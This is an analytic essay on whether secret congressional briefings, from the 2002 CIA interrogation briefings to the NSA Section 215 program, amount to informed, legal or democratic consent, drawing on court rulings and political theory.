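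Moskowitz did not include the September 2002 briefings. They may have had little to do with interrogation, which would support Graham. Or he may have been looking only for briefings that mentioned the tapes, a possibility the blog raises.

### Had the CIA already used waterboarding?

Pelosi said in December 2007 that she had attended one briefing, on 4 September 2002, and that the CIA had discussed techniques the administration was "considering using in the future". She repeated this the day after the list became public, in Pelosi (2009), *Pelosi Statement on Congressional Briefings on Enhanced Interrogation Techniques*. On 14 May 2009 she added that the CIA had told her it was not using waterboarding, and she accused the agency of misleading Congress. By the time of the 2002 briefing, the CIA had waterboarded Abu Zubaydah dozens of times.

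Panetta replied the next day in a message to his staff. He wrote that misleading Congress was "against our laws and our values", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Panetta disputes Pelosi's charge*. Emptywheel's *The Two Torture Tape Suspects, the Pelosi Briefing, and the Panetta Statement* (2009) quotes him as adding that CIA records from September 2002 indicated that its officers had "briefed truthfully" and had described the techniques used on Abu Zubaydah. But he again left it to Congress to weigh the evidence.

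Goss had contradicted the Democrats in The Washington Post in late April. He was astonished that members claimed not to have understood that the CIA would actually use the techniques it had described to them. He thought anyone with real concerns should have raised them at once with the briefers, the committee chairs or the White House, rather than "quietly filed away" a memorandum in case the politics changed. Emptywheel's *WaPo Doubles Down on Conflict Over Truth* (2009) points out that he was describing a series of briefings, not only the one he attended with Pelosi.

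The two senators' accounts also differed. Graham said in WBUR's *Graham Pushback on Torture* (2009) that the CIA had not briefed him on these techniques while he was chairman. Shelby's office said officers had told him they were using waterboarding, according to The Hill's *Shelby says he was told of waterboarding; Graham's account differs*.

| Account | Briefing | What the CIA said |
|---|---|---|
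| CIA list, 2009 | 4 and 27 September | Described the techniques "that had been employed" on Abu Zubaydah; the entries do not name them |
| Muller's letter, 2003 | "Last September" | Lawyers had found the techniques lawful |
| Pelosi | 4 September | The techniques were lawful and might be used; waterboarding was not in use |
| Goss | The briefings in general | The CIA was going to use the techniques |
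| Graham | 27 September | Nothing about these techniques |
| Shelby's office | 27 September | The CIA was using waterboarding |

Goss's version is closer to Pelosi's than the quarrel suggested. He wrote that members understood what the CIA was going to do, and Pelosi said that the agency described what it might do. Neither clearly said that the officers reported having already done it.

Muller's letter, written within six months of the briefings, is the oldest of these accounts. In it, the CIA's top lawyer confirms that officers told the leaders the techniques were lawful, which only Graham disputes, but leaves unclear whether they said anything about use. He also appears to have counted Harman among those who heard this in September, although the CIA's own list does not place her at either briefing, so he may already have been unsure who attended.

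The CIA's list has an advantage over the members' recollections because, according to Panetta, it came from records made in 2002. Those records still offer the best chance of settling the dispute, but the published list shows at most that officers described some techniques they had used, not that they mentioned waterboarding. Panetta would not vouch for its accuracy.

The dispute also matters less to consent than both sides assumed, because under either account the CIA lacked informed consent for what it did in August 2002. If the officers said they had already waterboarded Abu Zubaydah, Pelosi knew more, but she could not have agreed beforehand to something that was over. If they said only that the method was lawful and might be used, she could have objected before the next use, and her silence looks more like permission. But she would have stayed silent in the false belief that the agency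 had not yet used it.

### Reasons to remember differently

By 2009 everyone involved had something to lose. CIA officers faced a possible criminal investigation, which the attorney general opened in August, and the agency would look less like it had acted on its own if it had told Congress the truth. Goss had led the CIA when it destroyed the tapes. Pelosi was Speaker and a prominent critic of the program, and Republicans called her a hypocrite because she had apparently done little to change it when she first learned about it.

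Even Pelosi's own account left her open to that charge. She acknowledged on 14 May that an aide had told her in February 2003 that officials had briefed the committee's leaders on the use of certain techniques. The CIA listed that aide, Michael Sheehy, as present at both House briefings. By February 2003, Pelosi knew that the program had gone beyond planning, and she left it to Harman to object.

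The accounts could differ without anyone having lied. "Waterboarding" meant little to most people in 2002, but by 2009 it was the best-known word in the debate. A member who heard a list of ten techniques might easily remember the assurance that they were legal and forget what was on the list. A briefer who had discussed the program every day for months might remember explaining something he had only implied. But both Republicans remembered fuller briefings than both Democrats did, so it is hard to attribute the whole difference to ordinary forgetting.

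### The 2014 findings and the replies

The Senate committee's staff spent over three years reading more than six million pages of CIA material. The committee approved the resulting study in December 2012 by nine votes to six and released a summary two years later. One of the study's twenty findings was that the CIA had "actively avoided or impeded congressional oversight of the program".

The committee gave several grounds for this. The CIA did not brief the Senate committee's leaders until after it had used the techniques, ignored Graham, and resisted Rockefeller's attempts to investigate. Until September 2006 it declined to answer other members' questions about interrogation. The information it provided before and after that date was often wrong. For example, officers told members that interrogations had produced intelligence available from no other source, but the committee examined twenty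 of the most prominent successes the agency claimed and found each claim wrong in fundamental respects.

If the committee was right about those claims, members could recall a briefing word for word and still not know what they had supposedly agreed to. A leader who believed that waterboarding had stopped specific attacks had a strong reason to stay silent, and the CIA was the only source for that belief.

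In *Minority Views*, six Republican senators rejected the finding (Chambliss, Burr and colleagues, 2014). They counted more than 35 CIA briefings for the Senate committee's members and staff between 2002 and 2008, and more than 30 for the House committee's. They attributed the late start of the briefings to the August recess, when interrogators began using the approved techniques. They added that Rockefeller could have read the documents he wanted in 2006. The administration had refused to give them to the full committee but kept them available to its leaders and staff directors.

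The recess explains a few weeks of delay in August, but not why the agency said nothing to the leaders in July, when it was seeking the Justice Department's approval, or why Graham and Shelby were not briefed until 27 September. The senators agreed that the CIA should have briefed the full committee much earlier, but they defended the restriction as lawful because they considered the program a covert action.

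Their more serious criticism is that the committee's staff did not interview anyone who had attended the restricted briefings. As a result, Chambliss and colleagues wrote, nobody could establish how much the CIA had told the leaders. The committee said a criminal investigation had made witnesses unavailable. That investigation closed on 30 August 2012, about three and a half months before the vote, and the Republicans thought this left time to interview them. The study is therefore strong evidence that the CIA's written claims were inaccurate, but much weaker evidence about what its officers said aloud in September 2002.

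The CIA sent its own response in June 2013, which was the source of the Republicans' point about the recess. The agency accepted responsibility for unauthorized conduct early in the program but objected to any suggestion that it continued throughout, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The SSCI Study of the CIA's Detention and Interrogation Program*.

### The program Panetta disclosed

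On 24 June 2009, six weeks after defending the CIA against Pelosi, Panetta told both intelligence committees about a counterterrorism program that the agency had hidden from Congress since 2001. He had learned of the program the day before and cancelled it. Seven Democrats on the House committee then wrote to him that he had testified that senior officials concealed significant actions from all members of Congress.

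The New York Times reported in July that the CIA had kept quiet about the program on Vice President Cheney's orders. According to press accounts, the program was a plan to send small teams to kill or capture al-Qaeda leaders, and it had never become fully operational. Its defenders argued that the agency had no duty to report something it had not carried out.

Some Democrats treated the disclosure as support for Pelosi. It weakens Panetta's general assurance that the CIA did not mislead Congress, but it is not evidence of what officers told her at the 2002 briefing. It also exposed a problem that better minutes could not have solved, because no meeting was held.

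### Records that would settle a dispute

Graham proposed that members sign off on the record of each briefing. The CIA's practice was to have one of its officers write a memorandum, sometimes years later, which the members never checked. If Goss and Pelosi had initialed a one-page summary the week of their briefing, it would have taken minutes in 2009 to establish what they had been told about waterboarding.

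A signature would have to mean only that the summary was accurate. If officials could present it as approval, members would either refuse to sign or sign and be treated as having consented. A member who disagreed with the summary could add a note. The risk to secrecy would be small, since the agency already writes these memoranda and the committees have secure offices, where Rockefeller kept his letter about the NSA program.

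Keeping the slides would also help. In September 2003 the CIA showed the leaders of both committees a slide that named and compared its ordinary and enhanced techniques. A copy would prove that a member had seen the word "waterboard", but not that anyone had told the member how often interrogators used it.

Written questions are better for that purpose because a member can ask exactly what she wants to know and, unlike in a meeting, has a record of any evasive answer. Harman's letter is the most reliable document in this affair. Muller's reply was evasive, but Harman had it in writing and could have taken it to the White House, which is roughly what Goss later said a worried member should do.

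If the 2010 rule on recording who received a finding had applied in 2002, the CIA would not have given Graham three wrong dates. The rule would not have changed the argument between Pelosi and Goss, who agreed about the date but disagreed about what the officers said.

### Information and answerability

The interrogation briefings did not give congressional leaders the information that consent requires. By the CIA's own account, the first briefing came after the interrogations it covered, and the Senate committee found later ones inaccurate. Republicans replied mainly that the agency held many briefings. That shows the agency was willing to talk to Congress, but members needed to know what interrogators were doing and whether it worked, and nobody has shown that the leaders knew either in 2002.

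Answerability was weaker, because elections came before voters knew what the members had been told. House members faced voters in November 2002 and again in 2004, before Bush acknowledged the program. Harman was re-elected twice before she could mention her letter. By the time the public heard the competing versions, Bush had left office and Goss and Graham had left Congress.

Voters in 2009 also had no way to decide whether to blame Pelosi for knowing about the waterboarding and saying nothing, or the CIA for deceiving her. Ruth would have the same problem if the broker swore that he had warned Daniel about a lien on her house, Daniel swore that the broker had not, and there was no letter or signed note to show who was right.

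It is fair to resolve such doubts against the side that controls the record. The CIA chose when to brief the members and what to tell them, and it wrote the only official memoranda. It could easily have asked them to confirm a summary. An administration that cites a briefing as evidence of consent should have to prove what its officers said. The CIA's own director would not claim that such proof was possible for the September 2002 briefings.

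## Whether a secret briefing counts in law as approval by Congress

The Constitution does not let eight members approve a program for Congress, so even a perfect record of what they heard in a briefing and how they replied would not prove that Congress had legally approved it. An administration that claims such approval has to argue that Congress as a whole gave it, either by leaving a known practice alone for years or by renewing a law after officials had explained how they used it. Courts have accepted both arguments in some cases, but they have disagreed about how many people must know of a practice before silence or renewal counts as approval.

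### Why one chamber cannot act for Congress

*INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court decision that would probably rule out a veto for the eight, also shows why they cannot approve a program for Congress. Jagdish Chadha had stayed in the United States after his student visa expired. An immigration judge let him remain, but the law allowed either chamber of Congress to cancel such decisions with a resolution. In December 1975 the House did so for Chadha and five other people, without a recorded vote and before most members had seen the text of the resolution.

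The Court ruled 7–2 for Chadha. Chief Justice Warren Burger treated the resolution as legislation because it changed Chadha's legal rights. It therefore needed "passage by a majority of both Houses and presentment to the President", as quoted in Ballotpedia's *Immigration and Naturalization Service (INS) v. Chadha*. In a passage on Open Casebook, Burger counted only four provisions of the Constitution that let one chamber act alone with the force of law. The House can impeach officials, and the Senate can try them, confirm appointments and approve treaties.

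Justice Byron White dissented. According to Teaching American History's *Immigration and Naturalization Service v. Chadha*, he thought modern government needed more flexibility than Burger's formal rule allowed. White's view would still do little to help an administration that cites a Gang of Eight briefing as approval by Congress, because he was defending vetoes that Congress had written into statutes, and the covert action law gives the eight no vote.

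If the 435 members of the House cannot change someone's legal rights by themselves, eight leaders cannot either. If a statute forbids a kind of surveillance without a court order, the leaders cannot make it lawful by agreeing to it, because changing a statute takes another statute. If no law forbids the surveillance and the president already has the power to order it, the president doesn't need their permission.

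### When silence can count as approval

The government's best argument is acquiescence. If presidents have done something for decades and Congress has known and never objected, a court may conclude that Congress accepts it. This argument does not depend on the eight leaders speaking for anyone else. The Constitution leaves much of the boundary between Congress and the president unclear, and long practice can show where both have understood it to be.

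The idea draws heavily on *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). During the Korean War, President Truman ordered the government to take over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike, and the Supreme Court ruled that he lacked the power to do so. In an influential concurring opinion, Justice Robert Jackson wrote that presidents are strongest when Congress has authorized their action and weakest when they act against a statute. Where Congress has neither granted nor denied the power, he thought its "inertia, indifference or quiescence" might sometimes allow the president to act. Justice Felix Frankfurter would have given weight to a "systematic, unbroken" practice that Congress had long known about and never questioned.

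Truman publicly told every member of Congress about the seizure the next morning and wrote again twelve days later. Congress took no action, but he still lost, partly because Congress had already chosen a different policy in 1947, when it considered and rejected a similar power.

The argument succeeded in *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981), which arose from the hostage crisis in Tehran. To free the hostages, President Carter agreed to end Americans' lawsuits against Iran in U.S. courts and send the claims to an international tribunal. Dames & Moore, an engineering company that said Iran owed it more than $3 million, challenged the deal. The Court found no statute that authorized the president to suspend the claims. But presidents had been settling such claims with foreign governments since 1799, and Congress had passed a law creating a procedure for distributing the money. Justice William Rehnquist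 wrote that a long practice "known to and acquiesced in by Congress" raised a presumption that Congress had consented.

A president could make a similar argument about Gang of Eight briefings, which have gone on since 1980 and which Congress kept when it revised the law in 1991 and 2010. This is a good argument that Congress accepts the channel, but it does not show that Congress accepts whatever a president reports through it. If Ruth has let the broker telephone Daniel for years, she has accepted the calls, but not every sale the broker mentioned in them.

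The claims settlements in *Dames & Moore* were also public. Any member who disliked them could have introduced a bill, and any company that lost money could have asked a member to do so. Most members cannot object to a program that only eight of them know about, so a court can infer nothing from their silence.

### The Justice Department's 2006 paper

FISA appeared to forbid the NSA's warrantless surveillance, so the Bush administration had to defend the program's legality. On 19 January 2006 Attorney General Alberto Gonzales sent the Senate majority leader the Department of Justice's legal analysis, *Legal Authorities Supporting the Activities of the National Security Agency* (2006). In describing the surveillance, it mentions that officials had briefed leaders of both parties "more than a dozen times". That sentence immediately follows an account of the program's 45-day reviews and of monitoring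 by the NSA's general counsel and inspector general, so the briefings appear as one more safeguard. The department's summary of its legal argument does not mention them.

The department relied instead on the Authorization for Use of Military Force, which Congress had passed publicly three days after the September 2001 attacks. FISA prohibited electronic surveillance "except as authorized by statute", and the department argued that the force authorization was such a statute because armies at war have always intercepted enemy communications. On that reading, Bush was acting with Congress's authorization, the situation in which Jackson had thought a president's power was greatest. The department had already set out its position in a letter to members of the intelligence committees on 22 December 2005, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Presidential Authority to Conduct Warrantless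 Electronic Surveillance to Gather Foreign Intelligence Information*.

The department's lawyers had good reason to cite the briefings if they thought a court would treat them as consent. They argued instead that Congress had consented through a law that both chambers had passed and the president had signed, the process *Chadha* requires for legislative action.

Their reading of the force authorization also had problems. The law does not mention surveillance, and FISA already contained a rule for wartime, the 15-day exception that John Yoo had overlooked. In *Hamdan v. Rumsfeld*, decided in June 2006, the Supreme Court refused to read the same authorization as expanding the president's power to hold military trials. In 2008 Congress amended FISA to say that only an express statutory authorization could permit surveillance outside its procedures. The War Powers Resolution similarly bars inferring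 permission for hostilities from a spending bill that does not specifically grant it.

### What members could read about Section 215

The NSA's collection of telephone records is a better test of the government's argument, because Congress voted on the law behind it. Section 215 of the Patriot Act of 2001 let the FBI ask the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (FISC), which usually hears only the government's side, for an order to produce "any tangible things" relevant to a terrorism investigation. In 2006 the court began authorizing part of the program Bush had started in 2001 under this section. Telephone companies gave the NSA daily records of their customers' calls, including the numbers and length of each call but not what anyone said. The government argued that all the records were relevant because analysts could not know in advance which ones would reveal a terrorist's contacts.

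Section 215 was temporary, so Congress had to keep renewing it. When lawmakers re-enact a statute without change, courts presume that they knew how judges and agencies had interpreted it and that they adopted that interpretation. This is called ratification, and it avoids the difficulty in *Chadha* because both chambers vote and the president signs. But the presumption normally applies to interpretations that anyone can look up, and the FISC published no opinion authorizing the telephone program until 2013.

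Before the 2010 vote, the intelligence committees asked the executive branch to let every member of Congress learn about the program, and it supplied a five-page classified paper. The leaders of the Senate committee invited all senators to read it on 23 February, and Silvestre Reyes, who chaired the House committee, invited all representatives the next day. The section was due to expire at the end of that month, so members had only days to read the paper.

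The paper was accurate on the most important point, that the court's orders covered "substantially all of the telephone calls" the companies handled, including calls within the United States. Members had to read it in a secure room, for a limited time. They could not bring their own staff or discuss the program with them afterwards, but committee staff and executive branch officials could answer questions.

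In February 2011 the Justice Department sent both committees an updated paper and wrote that making it available to all members would be an effective way to inform the debate. The Senate committee invited other senators to read it. The House committee, under its new chairman, Mike Rogers, did not share it with representatives outside the committee. In May the Senate renewed the section by 72 votes to 23 and the House by 250 to 153.

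The House would have rejected the renewal if 49 of its supporters had voted against it. Nobody knows whether the paper would have changed that many votes, but far more than 49 representatives were never invited to read it.

During the 2011 debate Ron Wyden, who sat on the intelligence committee, warned the Senate that "many Members of Congress have no idea" how the executive branch was secretly interpreting the law. He could not say publicly what the interpretation was. Even the committees may not have been fully informed, since Emptywheel claims that they received some of the surveillance court's rulings only after Congress had renewed the section.

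### Two courts that found approval

In June 2013 Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, leaked documents that exposed the program. On 29 August Judge Claire Eagan of the surveillance court (FISC) signed a classified opinion, *BR 13-109 Amended Memorandum Opinion and Primary Order* (2013), which held that Congress had ratified the program in 2011. The court published the opinion in mid-September at her request.

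Eagan admitted that the presumption could be "easily overcome" when the relevant rulings were classified. She thought it held here because each member had been offered an opportunity to learn about the program. In her view, the court should not consider how many of the 535 members had taken that opportunity, since courts look at what Congress does as a whole. She added that either chamber could have debated the subject in secret session.

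Her reasoning depended on a factual mistake. She inferred from the Justice Department's letters that the 2011 paper would reach all members, but most of the House never got access to it. Representatives who had served in 2010 might have read the earlier version, but those who first took office in 2011 had no such chance, and they were unlikely to call for a secret debate about a program they had never heard of. The same court, the FISC, later repeated in its *BR 13-158 Memorandum and Primary Order* (2013) that every member had had "the opportunity to learn about" the program before the 2011 vote.

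The American Civil Liberties Union had sued to stop the collection. On 27 December 2013 William Pauley, a federal district judge in New York, dismissed the case, *ACLU v Clapper*. He wrote that because of what the House committee had done, dozens of representatives elected in 2010 had never been able to read the paper, and he called this "problematic". But he found that Congress had ratified the program, because in his view the executive branch had reported to the intelligence and judiciary committees as the law required.

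Pauley was right that the executive branch should not take the blame for the House committee's decision. Officials kept their side of the arrangement, but that cannot show what the rest of the House knew.

Pauley was more persuasive about James Sensenbrenner, a senior Republican who told the court he would not have voted to renew the section unchanged if he had known the program's full scope. Pauley called this claim "curious", because Sensenbrenner could have read the 2010 paper and belonged to the Judiciary Committee, which received regular reports on how the court interpreted the section. That access makes his complaint weaker than that of a member who never knew such reports existed.

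### The Second Circuit's rejection

On 7 May 2015 the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, disagreed with Pauley and found the program unlawful in *ACLU v. Clapper* (2015). Judge Gerard Lynch's opinion rested mainly on the wording of Section 215. He reasoned that a law about records relevant to an investigation did not cover everyone's records in case they became useful later, and that re-enacting a statute cannot give it a meaning its words do not allow.

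Lynch then rejected ratification for a separate reason. Congress, he wrote, "cannot reasonably be said to have ratified a program" that many of its members and the entire public did not know about. The government replied that courts do not usually count how many legislators understood an interpretation. Lynch agreed that they usually need not, because people who dislike a public interpretation can complain to their representatives, and if members remain unaware of it, probably few people objected. Here, nobody outside the government could complain, and the controversy after Snowden's leak made it hard to believe that there had been no opposition.

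This answers Eagan's point about opportunity. A court can ignore how many members read a document when the public can alert them to what it says. The public cannot do so when the document is kept in a locked room, so whether each member went to read it matters much more.

In the same case, the court also considered whether Congress had meant to bar such lawsuits, and urged caution in "inferring a Congressional command from Congressional silence" (quoted in Above the Law's *Second Circuit Blasts NSA Phone Metadata Collection Program*, 2015).

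In *On the Second Circuit's Section 215 Decision* (2015), David Kris, a former head of the Justice Department's National Security Division, read the ruling to mean that Congress cannot ratify a court's interpretation of a statute by re-enacting the statute unless the public knows about the interpretation. He thought the best defense of such a rule was that ratification changes what a statute means without changing its words, so courts should be reluctant to find that it has occurred.

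The ruling was narrow in other respects. The court did not decide whether the program violated the Constitution, and it declined to halt the program immediately. Judge Robert Sack, concurring in *ACLU, et al. v. Clapper, et al*, pointed out that Congress could in effect overrule the decision by passing a statute.

### The USA FREEDOM Act

Congress was already debating Section 215, which was due to expire on 1 June 2015. The Congressional Research Service noted that one bill would have renewed it without changes. Before the ruling, supporters could have expected such a renewal to continue the program. After a federal appeals court publicly ruled that the same text did not allow the program, an unchanged renewal might have ratified either reading.

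Congress avoided that problem by changing the text. The USA FREEDOM Act, which became law on 2 June, replaced bulk collection with requests based on suspicion about particular people. It left the old section in force for 180 days before the new limits began. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *ACLU v. Clapper*, the government asked the surveillance court on the day the Act became law to let it resume bulk collection for those 180 days. It argued that Congress had implicitly endorsed this by delaying the limits. The court agreed at the end of June.

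The ACLU asked the Second Circuit to stop the collection. Emptywheel's *Beware FISCR Fast Track* (2015) describes a filing that used the ratification argument against the government. According to the filing, Congress had explicitly acknowledged the appeals court's ruling and left the old section unchanged, so it must have ratified the view that bulk collection was illegal.

The two sides drew opposite conclusions from the 180-day transition. On 29 October the Second Circuit sided with the government and held that the new act authorized bulk collection during that period, as Quinta Jurecic (2015) reported in *CA2 Denies Injunctive Relief in ACLU v. Clapper*. In May the same court had refused to infer approval from two secretive renewals, but it now found authority in a law that did not expressly grant it. By then every member of Congress knew what the NSA was collecting, and Congress had just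 set a date for the collection to end.

### How the inference changes with who knows

| Who knew | Example | Weight as legal approval by Congress |
|---|---|---|
| Eight leaders or fewer | NSA surveillance before December 2005 | Almost none, because they cannot legislate and nobody else could object |
| Whole committees | Section 215 before the 2010 paper | Little, because a committee cannot vote for the rest of its chamber |
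| Senators who chose to read, but only part of the House | Section 215 in 2011 | Disputed; two courts accepted it and an appeals court rejected it |
| All members who chose to read | Section 215 in 2010 | Somewhat better, though the Second Circuit rejected this too |
| Everyone | Claims settlements; the 2015 transition | Substantial, unless a statute forbids the practice |

Briefing forty members instead of eight adds people who can ask questions and write bills, but a court still cannot treat their silence as a decision by the other 495 members of Congress. The largest change comes when the public finds out, because members who have done nothing can then expect someone to ask them why.

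This standard may make it impossible for Congress to approve a secret program by renewing a law. But Congress can still pass a law that gives legal force to a classified annex describing the program, as it does for intelligence budgets, and let all members read the annex before they vote. Members would then have adopted a text that covers the program, and a court would not need to guess what their silence meant.

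Appropriations raise the same issue. In *Ex parte Endo* (1944), the Supreme Court ordered the release of Mitsuye Endo, a loyal American citizen whom the government was holding in a camp for Japanese Americans. The government argued that Congress had ratified such detention by paying for the camps. The Court held that Congress can ratify a policy through spending, but only if the appropriation plainly shows that Congress meant to grant the exact power claimed, which a lump sum for the whole camp program did not. That year Congress was also funding the atomic bomb under the heading "Expediting Production", from which most members could learn even less about what they were funding.

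Courts can rarely apply these distinctions while a program is secret. Pauley observed that the ACLU would never have learned of the order covering its telephone records without Snowden's leak. Lynch suggested that he and the surveillance court may have reached different conclusions partly because his court had heard both sides. Until a program becomes public, lawyers who work for the president usually decide whether Congress has acquiesced in it.

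## Whether a few representatives can consent in secret for the public

A president could accept that a briefing does not legally count as approval and still claim that it made a secret decision democratic, because elected leaders of both parties knew about the decision and let it go ahead. This is a claim about legitimacy, the right to decide on other people's behalf. Some political theorists think officials can get that right, even for a secret decision, from the public rules that let them keep secrets. Others think it depends on whether voters can judge the officials afterwards.

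### Authority from a public rule

The philosopher Dorota Mokrosinska (2018) argues in *Why states have no right to privacy* that citizens can authorize a policy without knowing what it is. Laws bind people because a legislature passed them properly, so a driver who thinks a speed limit is foolish still has to obey it. Philosophers call this kind of authority content-independent. Mokrosinska reasons that if a policy's authority does not depend on what citizens think of its content, it does not depend on their knowing the content either. They need to know only who decides, by what procedure and within what limits.

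Her argument applies well to the Gang of Eight. Voters elect Congress, and Congress passed section 3093 in public, so anyone can read that a president may start a covert action after telling only eight leaders. A covert action that follows this procedure would then get its authority from a law that voters' representatives made openly.

The philosopher Christopher Kutz objects that people who do not know what their state is doing can neither agree nor disagree with it. Mokrosinska replies that citizens authorize the power to decide, not each decision. She gives the example of someone who asks a friend to plan her birthday party as a surprise. The friend may then hide a letter about the arrangements from her, because she has agreed not to see it. But that agreement would not allow the friend to sell her car to pay for the party.

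Mokrosinska defends only shallow secrets, which citizens know exist without knowing what they contain. If citizens do not even know that a secret exists, she calls it deep, and they cannot hold officials to account for it. The Manhattan Project was a deep secret, so she considers its secrecy undemocratic even if it was justified. She compares such cases to breaking into a stranger's car to take an accident victim to hospital.

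Covert actions reported to the eight are hard to classify in this scheme. The public knows that such actions happen, so the general practice is a shallow secret, but it doesn't know of any particular action. The other committee members now receive a general description, which makes an action a shallow secret for about three dozen more people and leaves it a deep one for everyone else. The NSA's warrantless surveillance is easier to classify. FISA required the government to get a court order, so citizens who relied on the law believed it was doing so when it was not.

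Hanna Pitkin's *The Concept of Representation* (1967) gives a reason to doubt that authorization is enough. She traced to Thomas Hobbes the view that a representative is anyone whom others have authorized to act for them. In her judgment, this view describes only how the relationship starts, so it provides no way to distinguish a good representative from one who ignores the people represented. On this view, Daniel represents Ruth from the moment she signs the power of attorney, whatever he then does with her house. Pitkin thought that representing people also meant acting in their interest and responding to their wishes.

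Another problem with Mokrosinska's argument from authorization is that it gives the eight leaders' consent no role, even if it shows that the president had authority to act. If section 3093 gives a covert action its authority, the action has that authority once the president has followed the procedure. Objections from all eight leaders would not change that, because the law lets the president proceed anyway. The argument also makes three of the five conditions (information, deliberation and the power to refuse) unnecessary, since a leader who understood nothing and said nothing would satisfy the procedure. It does require answerability, and for that Mokrosinska relies largely on oversight committees that meet in secret.

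### Judging the secrecy itself

In "Democratic Secrecy" (1999), Dennis Thompson wrote that citizens can hold officials accountable only if they know "what officials are doing and why", as Mokrosinska quotes him. He allowed for some secrecy but asked for "second-order publicity about first-order secrecy", meaning that officials should say openly what kinds of things they keep secret, why, and by what process.

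Thompson and Amy Gutmann had set out a similar test in *Democracy and Disagreement* (1996). Under it, a government may hide the details of a policy but not the policy itself, and citizens should be able to debate the policy beforehand and review the details later. The political theorist Rahul Sagar, in *On Combating the Abuse of State Secrecy*, illustrates the test with secret prisons. A government would need public approval to have them but would not have to say where they were.

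Section 3093 passes only part of this test. Congress publicly debated the reporting channel in 1980, 1991 and 2010, so citizens have had chances to judge how presidents keep covert actions secret, but not most of the policies that presidents report through it. President Bush could have met the test in 2001 by publicly asking Congress whether the NSA might intercept Americans' international calls without a warrant, while keeping the targets and methods secret.

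The Bush administration said that asking Congress to authorize the surveillance program openly would have helped the enemy. In *Congressional Oversight of National Security Activities*, the law professor Heidi Kitrosser (2008) found this reason weak. She argued that terrorists surely knew already that the United States could listen to them, and that officials claimed only that news of the program would remind terrorists of this or lead them to guess that the program was broader than they had assumed. Congress debated the subject in 2007 and 2008, and surveillance continued under new legislation. But newspapers had revealed the program by then, so an open debate gave away less than it would have in 2001.

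Sagar raises a harder objection, that explaining a secret can destroy it. If even confirming that a program exists would defeat its purpose, officials cannot defend it in public, and it is the executive branch that estimates the damage. He notes that for half a century officials refused to publish even the total intelligence budget. William Colby, a former Director of Central Intelligence, had warned Congress that a single figure would start an argument about why it had gone up or down, and that the argument would soon reach the details. The example now supports Thompson. In 2007, the year Sagar's article appeared, Congress required the government to publish the total, and the government has done so every year since without having to publish the breakdown.

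Thompson admitted that people who judge a policy in general terms often don't engage with what is controversial in a particular case. A voter might support covert action in general but be appalled to learn that the CIA had secretly paid for a candidate's campaign.

Later review is supposed to fill that gap. Jeremy Bentham argued that revealing a secret eventually stops being harmful, while the public always needs to judge its officials. But he conceded that a time limit on secrecy is hardly possible in defense and foreign relations, the fields in which covert action takes place. Section 3093 sets no date for telling the public anything. Kitrosser suggests a general rule that would make briefings and the discussion around them public after a number of years, with case-by-case exceptions. Such a rule would do more for accountability than anything in the present law, although many of the members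 would have left office by then.

Even if the public approved years later, that would not mean it had consented at the time. If Ruth learned of the sale five years later and was delighted with the price, she would have no complaint against Daniel, but it would still be false that she had agreed. Mokrosinska's essay *Secrecy, Democracy, Necessity* (Blog of the APA, 2026) draws this line using a distinction from the philosopher David Owen. Officials can justify an act with reasons they could have given beforehand. An act is merely vindicated if it broke a moral principle but the community, all things considered, has no reason to regret it. Americans may be glad that Roosevelt hid the atomic bomb project from nearly all of Congress, but that does not mean anyone had the authority to agree to it for them.

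Mokrosinska had already argued in *Necessary but Illegitimate* (2022) that necessity alone cannot make secrecy legitimate. Each new threat gives officials a reason to widen the exception for secrecy, until it has no limit. Section 3093 raises this worry because the president decides when "extraordinary circumstances" exist. But Congress also required written reasons, advance notice and a periodic review when the exception is used, so a president who complies can appeal to a public rule as well as to necessity.

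### Overseers whom voters cannot see

Sagar argues that even if all eight leaders questioned officials hard and acted only for the public good, voters would have no good reason to believe it, because they would lack the information that rational trust requires. He accepts that secret decisions can be legitimate in the "minimal" sense that people elected those who made them. His concern is how officials use the power to decide in secret and who would notice if they abused it.

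He starts from Alexander Hamilton's defense of Congress's control over military spending in *The Federalist*. Hamilton thought a conspiracy could not survive legislative debate, because at least one member would be sharp enough to detect it and honest enough to tell the voters. Members of a secret committee cannot tell the voters, so they have to settle disagreements by some rule, such as a majority vote. If most of them belong to the president's party, they may cover up for the president, and if most are opponents, they may use what they learn for partisan ends. On this account, adding secret overseers shifts the danger of abuse to them instead of removing it.

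Sagar later applied the point to small groups of briefed lawmakers. In a passage of his book *Secrets and Leaks* quoted in the Claremont Review of Books, he wrote that they would come under suspicion themselves because "their own conduct as overseers is shielded from public view".

Mokrosinska answers that better design can make such groups trustworthy. She recommends including opposition members and adding stages of review, so that overseers know others may later examine their work. If partisanship persists, a panel of independent experts could take over. She cites page 99 of Sagar's book for this last idea, but Sagar is arguing against it there. Sagar (2013), *Rahul Sagar's "Secrets and Leaks"*, explains that outside experts would struggle to tell a cover-up from a delicate diplomatic maneuver and have no objective way to weigh the risk of a leak. Citizens also could not tell whether a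 political faction had captured the panel. Sagar saw the criticism of the surveillance court after Snowden's disclosures as an example of the distrust he had predicted.

Most people accept jury verdicts even though jurors deliberate in secret. But trials are usually public, so anyone can compare the verdict with the evidence. After a Gang of Eight briefing, the public sees neither the evidence nor what the leaders concluded from it.

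Ordinary committees also get help from outsiders who notice problems. According to War on the Rocks, watchdog groups, lobbyists, think tanks and journalists support the intelligence committees far less than other committees. Researchers also have little outside evidence. Much useful oversight consists of telephone calls and emails between staff, which Amy Zegart describes as impossible to measure in *The Roots of Weak Congressional Intelligence Oversight*.

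Sagar's argument is mainly about accountability. Even if the eight leaders had full information, time to think and a real power to refuse, their constituents could not find out whether they had used them well. Sagar says that secret oversight may sometimes work, and his argument does not show that the eight have failed.

### The opposition's four seats

Four of the eight always come from the major party opposing the president, who cannot fill those seats with allies. This is the best evidence that the group represents more than the president's supporters. Sagar observed that the executive branch tends to keep likely critics uninformed, and after the NSA program became public, Senator Ron Wyden joked about his own ignorance, "What do I know? I'm only on the Intelligence Committee." But a president who notifies the eight under section 3093 must include the opposition's leaders.

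This is an advantage over a committee that the president's party controls. Opposition leaders have a motive to look for mistakes, and millions of people who voted against the president would rather have them do it than anyone in the administration. Germany has relied on a similar idea. Mokrosinska cites a description of the majority and minority taking turns chairing its intelligence oversight, to stop governing parties from using the intelligence services against their rivals.

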